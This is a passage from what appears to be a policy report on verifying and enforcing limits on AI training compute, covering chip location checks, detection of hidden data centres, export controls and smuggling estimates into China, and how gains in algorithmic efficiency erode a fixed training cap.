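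**Location checks** time how quickly a chip replies to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key in its hardware and sends back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the whole exchange takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, and probably within 400, since signals travel more slowly in optical fibre. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. Nvidia built optional software of this kind in 2025, first for its Blackwell chips.

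These checks can show which country or region a chip is in, but not which building. They would help confirm that millions of declared chips have stayed roughly where they should be. They are weaker against a government determined to cheat, which might extract the key from a chip and answer from a different device. It could also disconnect the chip. Inspectors would notice that the chip had stopped responding, but would still have to find out whether it had failed, gone into storage or been diverted to a secret project. A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that people can use many of the largest systems remotely through cloud services.

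**Satellite images** are useful for finding large sites, especially during construction. Anyone can buy them, and intelligence agencies have better ones. They show new buildings, cooling equipment and substations, but give only indirect evidence of what is inside. Epoch AI has mapped many of the largest AI data centres, and has estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, but its map covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. A government would find more, but it would also struggle to find small sites, or chips in ordinary data centres that also do other work.

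**Power and cooling** are harder to conceal than a building. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt, considers a data centre inside a mountain. The site would still need large transmission lines, which are expensive to bury and hard to bury unnoticed. Diesel generators would avoid the lines, but by the supplement's rough calculation, 10,000 chips would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty. The site's heat would also show up in thermal images.

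Electricity use gives only a rough count of chips, though. OpenAI has disclosed that its chips and their supporting equipment had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Even with that figure, Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, because the total depends on which chips the company uses. Inspectors can use power data to detect an undeclared site, but not to confirm that a declared site has exactly the right number of chips.

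Scher and colleagues would use all these methods except the location checks, along with intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would then move existing chips into fewer, monitored facilities. Moving the chips makes the inventory easier to maintain, because any large group of AI chips later found elsewhere is itself a breach.

### How small a site can be

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. In training, an H100 can do around 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 40% of its theoretical peak with 16-bit numbers. A thousand chips therefore do 4 × 10^17 operations per second:

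10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The table applies the same arithmetic to sites of different sizes.

| H100-class chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 kW | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 110,000 American homes. It needs its own substation, takes many months to build and is hard to explain as anything else. Foreign intelligence agencies would very probably notice it. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 1,100 homes, no more than many factories and hospitals use. The chips would fit in 125 servers and cost about $34 million at the H100's launch price. The United States alone has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, according to Stanford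 HAI, and almost any of them could hold 1,000 AI chips without looking different from above.

Physical detection can therefore support a cap of 10^26 FLOP but not a cap of 10^24, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A violator could break the lower cap from an ordinary building in a month, or possibly less. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24, which implies about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip. That speed is achievable with less precise numbers, and it would let a thousand chips finish in 12 days.

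The higher cap is difficult to enforce against a 10,000-chip site. The site draws 14 megawatts, which anyone looking closely at the building would notice, but which does not stand out among industrial users. A violator could reach 10^26 FLOP there in under ten months. Inspectors' chances of finding the site in time would depend heavily on whether they already knew that 10,000 chips were missing.

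Newer chips also weaken the power signature, because the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI already implies about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.4 for actual H100s. If the 1.1 kilowatts halves every 2.7 years, a site with the computing power of 1,000 H100s will need only about 0.3 megawatts by the end of 2030.

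### Training spread over many sites

A violator might also divide one large training run among many small sites. This used to be impractical because chips normally combine their results after every step, which may last only seconds. Companies therefore put the chips in one place and connect them with very fast links. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets each group of chips take hundreds of steps alone before combining results. This reduces communication so much that an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

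The public record is still modest, but it has grown quickly. A common approximation for the compute in a training run is 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) × the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 on three continents. It had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 a project called Templar released Covenant-72B, which volunteers had trained over the internet with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens:

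6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23

That is about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and half of the proposed 10^24 FLOP limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 times as much. Training over the internet is therefore already a problem for a very low cap, but there is no public evidence that it works at the frontier.

Large companies also train across several sites, but this affects detection less. In late 2025 Microsoft connected its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre so they could work on the same model. Both are enormous, and the Atlanta site was for a time the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors would easily find both sites, but would have to add up their compute when checking a training cap.

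A secret project could be much harder to detect if it spread its chips across many sites. Suppose a government divides 100,000 chips evenly among 100 sites. Each site would draw at most 1.4 megawatts, so satellite and power monitoring would probably miss most of them. The training run would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days if the chips lost no time to slow connections, or in two months if they lost half their time.

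However, a hundred sites also provide a hundred chances to make a mistake. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding any one site, and the chances are independent, the probability that they find at least one is over 99%:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

The chances of detecting each site would not be independent, since one government would use the same methods to hide them all. But each site still needs staff and maintenance, and finding one could lead inspectors to suppliers that the others share. Spreading the chips across many sites also doesn't hide the purchase of 100,000 chips. It therefore makes counting chip production more important relative to satellite images, but doesn't make detection hopeless.

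A project that hides only 1,000 chips at one site is harder to catch, because inspectors have only one 5% chance of finding it. Such a project could not train a model with 10^26 FLOP in any reasonable time, but it could run an existing one. Copies of a finished model can work on separate problems with little communication, so AI research labour is easier to spread over many sites than training is. Some post-training is also easier to spread. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Prime Intellect released in May 2025, contributors around the world ran the model to generate attempts at problems, and a central group of chips trained it on the results.

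### Counting a stock that keeps growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 50 million at the end of 2026 and 125 million at the end of 2027. An inventory that is 99.5% complete would miss 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, 250,000 in 2026 and 625,000 in 2027. Inspectors would have to become more accurate every year to keep the number missed constant.

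Before AI research is automated, inspectors can accept some errors in the chip count, as long as companies need the largest sites to compete. Getting far ahead takes a very large training run, and the largest sites are the easiest to find. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than new capacity worldwide.

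During the transition, more small sites matter, because chips that run AI researchers can be valuable without ever joining a large training run. H100-equivalents also become a less accurate measure, because they understate how much newer chips' larger memory and faster connections help agents. In a November comparison listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Inspectors would need to record the type of each chip as well as its speed.

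After automation, even a nearly perfect inventory may miss too many chips. The leading developers each had between about 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that many chips can support millions of expert researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, each chip supports roughly one or more. A thousand chips in an ordinary building could then do the work of a large laboratory. They would be 0.002% of a world stock of 50 million, and production records and power surveys are unlikely to be that accurate.

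Fast growth does help inspectors in one way, because it keeps most chips fairly new. If governments recorded every chip from the factory onwards from January 2027, and growth continued at 2.5 times a year, recorded chips would make up 60% of the world's compute after one year and 84% after two. The older chips, including any already hidden, would gradually wear out. They would also become outdated, since the last frontier model trained on a given type of chip usually appears about four years after the chip's release. If governments instead start recording chips only when they need a slowdown, and then stop or sharply reduce production, there would be too few new recorded chips to dilute the unrecorded stock. Inspectors would have to trace nearly the whole stock from old sales records, when its owners had the most reason to hide part of it.

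## Controlling the sale of chips across borders

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the longest real test of whether a government can enforce a limit on compute. They have helped keep China's stock of chips far below America's. But Chinese companies probably smuggle or rent around half of the compute they use, and the US government has never kept the same limit for two years.

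### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, first set general restrictions on advanced AI chips in October 2022. Its rule covered chips that could both compute quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips, kept most of their processing power, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of them, according to SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry.

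BIS tightened the rule in October 2023 so that slower connections no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before BIS required a licence for the chip in April 2025. Nvidia could design a chip to fit under each threshold, and BIS took a year to respond the first time and eighteen months the second.

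In January 2025 BIS published a much broader rule, the AI diffusion rule, which also covered the weights (the learned numbers) of some advanced models. It would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip sales almost everywhere. Of all the US rules, it came closest to the worldwide licensing that a general compute limit would need. Industry and several allies protested against it. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported.

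The US then loosened its policy on China. It allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but China restricted the imports. In December the US approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions in January. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and may ship China at most half as many units as they have shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen remote users. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early estimate of chip smuggling, thinks only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November (Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

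### The rules in December 2026

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It formally repeals the diffusion rule and makes three other main changes:

- A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to use advanced US chips if it provides a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides case by case and exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.
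- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a design from a customer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip.

BIS lists no change to the H200 policy among the rule's effects, so H200 sales still get case-by-case review, while more powerful chips face a presumption of denial.

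The meaning of "significant" matters a great deal. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is low enough to catch any rental that could train a frontier model. But it applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could perhaps rent just under the limit from many unconnected ones. Those chips would be of little use for one large training run, but they would be enough to run thousands of AI researchers on separate problems.

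Congress is considering laws that would go further, and IFP supports three of them. The Chip Security Act would require AI chips to support location checks, which are precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put into law the ban on selling China the most advanced chips, so that an administration could not lift it alone. The MATCH Act would extend controls on chipmaking equipment, and in the autumn it was due to go into the annual defence bill.

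### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. It combines two calculations:

1. **Diversion.** Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this for chips that may never have reached China, then raises it for cases nobody has discovered. It assumes that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, though the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The median result is 530,000.
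2. **Resale.** Journalists have found dozens of dealers selling restricted chips inside China, where the trade is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by their likely sales and adds an allowance for chips that bypass them. The median result is 700,000.

The detection rate in the first calculation is largely a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged chips. In one, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model does allow for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

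Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips for 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed part of its resale method from CNAS, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

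Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that China can legally buy, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers.

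Nanos and colleagues conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That equals about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or more if many of the chips are newer. This total would be above Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range, and it covers most of an additional year. Outsiders can't check it because much of the supporting data is available only to their firm's paying customers.

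### What the prosecutions reveal

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. They say that at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the charges. Investigators knew something was wrong before the charges, because BIS had held shipments to the company receiving the servers. But if ten months is typical of large cases, a violator has plenty of time to use the chips before being charged.

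Many of the warning signs were also visible at the time of sale. Grunewald points out that the servers that reportedly went to one Bangkok firm would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. In most of the known cases, an obscure company ordered and received far more chips than its business could explain. Other buyers were less conspicuous. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records to trace some restricted chips to universities. Chinese financing documents also indicate that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned servers inside China. According to the same documents, the servers belong to a company that distributes drones, and an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary had sold them to it. Moonshot disputes this account.

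In the largest cases, therefore, the main failure was that sellers and officials did not act on what they could see. A chip registry would help only if someone had the duty and the incentive to stop a suspicious sale.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally avoid most of this trouble by renting chips abroad. A data centre in Malaysia with a non-Chinese owner could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent all of them to a Chinese company. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on rented chips in Thailand. They were Nvidia GB300s, which no American company could legally sell to China. BIS began to map these arrangements only in August 2026, after Kimi K3's release drew attention to them (Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

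Rented compute is harder to estimate than smuggled chips because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could raise China's compute by over 60%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, including rentals, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Combining that with Epoch AI's figures gives a rough breakdown:

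| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.7 million |
| Rented abroad (the remainder) | 0.9 million |
| Total | 2.8 million |

On these figures, smuggling and renting provide a little over half of the total, while Grunewald puts their share at almost half. The exact split is uncertain because the estimates come from different analysts and may refer to different dates, but both routes are clearly large.

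Within about two weeks of the November rule, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. Data-centre operators renting to Chinese companies were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. Operators already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule still doesn't cover some rentals, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

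This speed is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a slowdown through chip supply. BIS took four years to cover remote access, but once it acted, companies and banks did much of the enforcement themselves to avoid penalties.

### What China can make for itself

No reliable public count of Chinese AI chip production exists. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5 times in 2025, to 20 million H100-equivalents, it grew by about 12 million. IFP estimates that the US produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, which implies that China made very roughly 120,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's 6% share of AI chips would imply about 720,000 if its chips were as fast as the average. That is probably too high, because Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's newest, and Epoch AI's figures leave only about 1.2 million for all of China's legal imports and domestic production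 over several years.

Factory capacity was still scarce in 2026. Fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for advanced production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and Huawei had taken 43% of it, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. SMIC also depends on foreign equipment. It can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older machines that work with deep ultraviolet light. Current controls do not impose a countrywide ban on selling those older machines to China, which is the main gap the MATCH Act would close.

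Memory is the other bottleneck. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with own-brand high-bandwidth memory but has not named the manufacturer. It may still be drawing on the stacks that Samsung shipped to China in late 2024. In September Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for its Ascend 950DT accelerator, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, because memory had become so expensive (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026). The September price is higher than that of an H100 at its launch in 2022.

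Anthropic argued in April 2025 that the latest Chinese chips nominally matched American ones in computing power but needed substantially more electricity and were hard to produce. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping chips from Chinese competitors, but the prices Chinese buyers pay for smuggled Nvidia hardware suggest that they also see a large difference in quality. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a black-market rack of Nvidia B300 chips cost $2.8 million by November.

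### Whether controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency

Supporters of export controls argue that China cannot replace American chips for years, so the US can use that time to manage the risks of AI and can offer access to chips in return for an agreement. Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a protected market and a strong reason to build their own supply chain. Once that supply chain exists, the US will no longer be able to slow China's AI development by withholding chips, and critics argue that the controls will make this happen sooner.

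Market share does not show how much computing power China has, although the figures seem to support the critics. Nvidia's share of China's AI accelerator market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of the market in future, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware). Even then, the market could be much smaller than it would have been with free trade.

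China's share of the world's owned compute was falling at the end of 2025, which supports the other side, because it means that China's own production had not made up for the chips it could no longer buy. But the US has lost much of its advantage through leaks. IFP says that the 50- to 100-fold US lead in production has become only a tenfold lead in access, because of H200 sales, smuggling, rentals and foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies.

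China's own decisions also complicate the critics' case. China restricted H20 imports just after the US allowed their sale again, and it imported few H200s. That suggests the government would now pursue self-sufficiency even if the US lifted all its controls, though the controls may well have started this policy.

On balance, the figures up to 2026 suggest that controls delay China from catching up in chip production, mainly because they limit its access to equipment and memory. Controls on finished chips alone would have given Chinese designers more customers without stopping factories from making their chips. However, if Chinese production doubled every year relative to American production, it would reach a tenth of the American level in only about two to three and a half years and match it in five and a half to seven. A tenth would be enough to supply a very large secret project, so the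 US could lose its ability to enforce a slowdown through chip supply years before China caught up.

### Denying chips to a rival, or limiting everyone's use of them

Export controls determine who gets chips, but a slowdown has to limit what everyone does with them, including companies in the country that makes the rules. The US controls have placed no limit on American AI development and may have sped it up. IFP supports tighter controls partly because, while supplies are short, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American organisations. The January 2026 rule explicitly protects American buyers by forbidding exports that would delay their orders.

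The two aims can also conflict. The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, a deal under which the US and China would pause software improvements while both built up large amounts of compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that China would nearly catch up with the US in compute, so it would be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead will find this objection persuasive. But a deal that preserved America's lead indefinitely would give China little reason to sign.

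A cap on research compute could reuse the November rule's procedures more easily than its policy. To comply with the rule, data-centre operators have to know who their customers are, who owns them and how much compute each one uses. A cap would need the same information. The main difference is that operators would have to report on American customers as well as Chinese ones. IFP also proposes a registry of buyers of American chips, which could later support an international agreement.

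Smuggling might be easier or harder to control under a mutual slowdown. The Chinese government does not treat the resale of restricted chips as a crime, but it could prosecute dealers if it had sincerely agreed to a limit. If it had signed in bad faith, smuggling would probably resemble what has happened since 2022, and might be worse because the state itself would be organising it. Scarcity would also raise the price of undeclared chips, which would increase the incentive to smuggle them.

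Companies would also resist limits. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove controls on its chips. It expects far greater pressure against carrying out Plan A's penalty for a breach, which is for the two countries to destroy each other's data centres, chip factories and robots. Nvidia was defending its sales to one country, whereas a binding limit on all large users of AI chips would affect most of its business and all of its biggest American customers.

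### What the record implies for each stage

Before AI research is automated, leaks on this scale weaken a limit without defeating it. Most known dealers in China sold chips in lots of a few dozen to a few thousand, while a competitive training run needs tens of thousands in one place or closely linked. Large rentals are the main exception, as in the case of Kimi K3. At this stage, an enforcer should therefore give priority to big data centres with foreign customers, and can tolerate missing some smaller shipments.

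During the transition, small lots of chips become more useful. If each H100-equivalent can support about one expert-level AI researcher, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling could support about 660,000 such researchers, even if no two buyers cooperated. Delays in enforcement also do more harm. In the Super Micro case, ten months passed between the alleged deliveries and the charges. At 1.9 times the old pace, a violator could make as much progress in that time as once took about nineteen months. Governments would need to stop suspicious sales in advance, because prosecuting people afterwards would be too slow.

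Cutting off chip sales after automation would come too late to have much effect, because a country would keep the chips it already has. Suppose its stock would normally grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. Without new chips, it would have 60% less compute than otherwise after a year, but only about 7% less after four weeks. The cutoff would therefore barely slow an intelligence explosion that took weeks.

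## Allowing for more efficient algorithms

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year, because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year and training becomes three times as efficient each year. An equally capable model would take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that more efficient algorithms cause two problems. Companies using monitored chips can eventually train dangerous models without exceeding the cap, so governments have to lower it. Small groups of unmonitored chips also become sufficient to train such models, and lowering the cap doesn't affect chips that inspectors can't find. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method that works.

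### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers mostly estimate the pace of algorithmic progress in one of two ways. They choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and draw a line through them. Or they fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date across many AI models.

The best-known early estimate used the statistical method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement per year. Their 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold improvement per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses this estimate as part of its baseline, partly because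 measurements of training and inference efficiency roughly agree.

Ho now thinks the pace is faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (early 2026) gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, including post-training. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which draws lines through the most efficient models at each capability level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) falls in between.

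| Source | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, recalculated with newer data | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | – | 16 to 60 |

Poor data explains some of the disagreement. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so many estimates rely on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extending that comparison over a year would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. The statistical method also has a weakness, because Ho assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports an argument that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

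The estimates also measure different things. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends heavily on inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. Epoch AI's data on individual models support this objection. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had six months earlier, with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. It used about one eleventh of the compute of GPT-5, which scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5.

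The faster catch-up rates matter for enforcement if a violator wants to reproduce something that already exists, because the violator knows it can be done and may have a finished model to learn from. Slower rates are more relevant to a violator trying to build something new. A government should probably plan for a rate of around 10 times a year, but check that its plan would still work at 30 times a year.

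### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single rate may be misleading if better methods help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Published estimates for changes the paper didn't test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76 times. Ho and colleagues had found a gain of 22,000 times over the same period.

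To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If this trend continued up to typical 2023 training runs of about 10^22 FLOP, switching to Transformers would have made training 352 times as efficient. With a better balance between model size and data, and some smaller changes, the total gain would be 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to Transformers and the better balance, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

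A 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over eleven years is a gain of 2.1 times a year, while the 76-fold gain available to small models is only 1.5 times a year. If future progress follows the same pattern, a violator with little compute will benefit much less from new methods than a large company will.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as a formula, in which C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

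C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 1, then C is 1 no matter how good the algorithms become. A small hidden project would never catch up, and a fixed cap would stop loosening once algorithms were good enough for the largest legal runs.

Scale dependence would also support felipecalerof's argument that a cap makes new methods harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that large tests are also easier for inspectors to detect, although developers needed very little compute to find about half of the innovations in two recent models.

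However, there are good reasons not to rely on this:

- **The evidence comes from tiny models.** The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large runs depend on extending a trend by several orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in historical data and found it negligible.
- **A hidden site is not small in the relevant sense.** A thousand H100s can do 10^24 FLOP in a month, nearly 80 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 3,360-fold gain. A violator would therefore already get most of the benefit of known methods. The effect would protect a cap only if future methods needed much larger runs still.
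- **A cap could change what researchers look for.** *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were expecting to do ever larger runs. Under a cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that work below it.
- **Better data may matter more.** Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

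Scale dependence may well give governments extra time, but it would be risky to choose a cap that works only if it does.

### How long a cap lasts

Suppose the largest legal training run uses C operations, and a hidden project can manage only C/k. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the hidden run achieves as much as (C/k) × g^t operations would today. The project reaches the capability that the cap allows today when the two are equal:

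(C ÷ k) × g^t = C

g^t = k

t = ln k ÷ ln g

The table gives the result in years.

| Hidden project's compute | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the cap | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| One hundredth | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| One thousandth | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the middle row describes a site that trains for a month on 1,000 H100s, and inspectors would probably miss such a site. If efficiency improves 10 times a year, then in about two years the site could train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today.

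The same formula shows how long governments can keep lowering the cap. If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, governments would have to cut a cap of 10^26 to 10^25 after one year and to 10^24 after two to hold the permitted capability constant. By then, they could no longer enforce the cap by looking for large sites.

Starting with a very low cap has a similar problem. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement. A developer could legally train an equally capable model after a year if efficiency tripled annually, or after less than six months if it improved tenfold annually. This is why the draft also restricts research.

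The formula depends on several assumptions, and most of them can fail in either direction.

The formula ln k ÷ ln g assumes that the hidden project's compute stays the same. If its compute also grows by a factor of h each year, the time falls to ln k ÷ ln(g × h). With g at 3 and compute growing 2.5 times a year, a project that starts with a hundredth of the cap needs 2.3 years instead of 4.2. Preventing new chips from reaching hidden sites would nearly double the time available in this case.

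It also assumes that the project can use the best methods available. If leading companies kept their methods secret, a violator would have to rediscover them, which would slow its progress. But methods are hard to keep secret. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

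Progress may be uneven, too. The first reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. If efficiency improves threefold a year, one such jump would take about two years off the time in the table. A slowdown might reduce g by leaving researchers less compute for experiments, while automated research might raise it considerably.

Finally, the formula gives the time a hidden project needs to reach today's capped capability, which may not be the dangerous level. If danger begins at ten times the cap and algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, the hidden project needs a year more than the formula gives. A company that obeys the law would reach the same level in one year, because it can already train at the cap. Governments therefore need to lower the cap well before they worry about small hidden sites.

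### Followers who don't need to start from scratch

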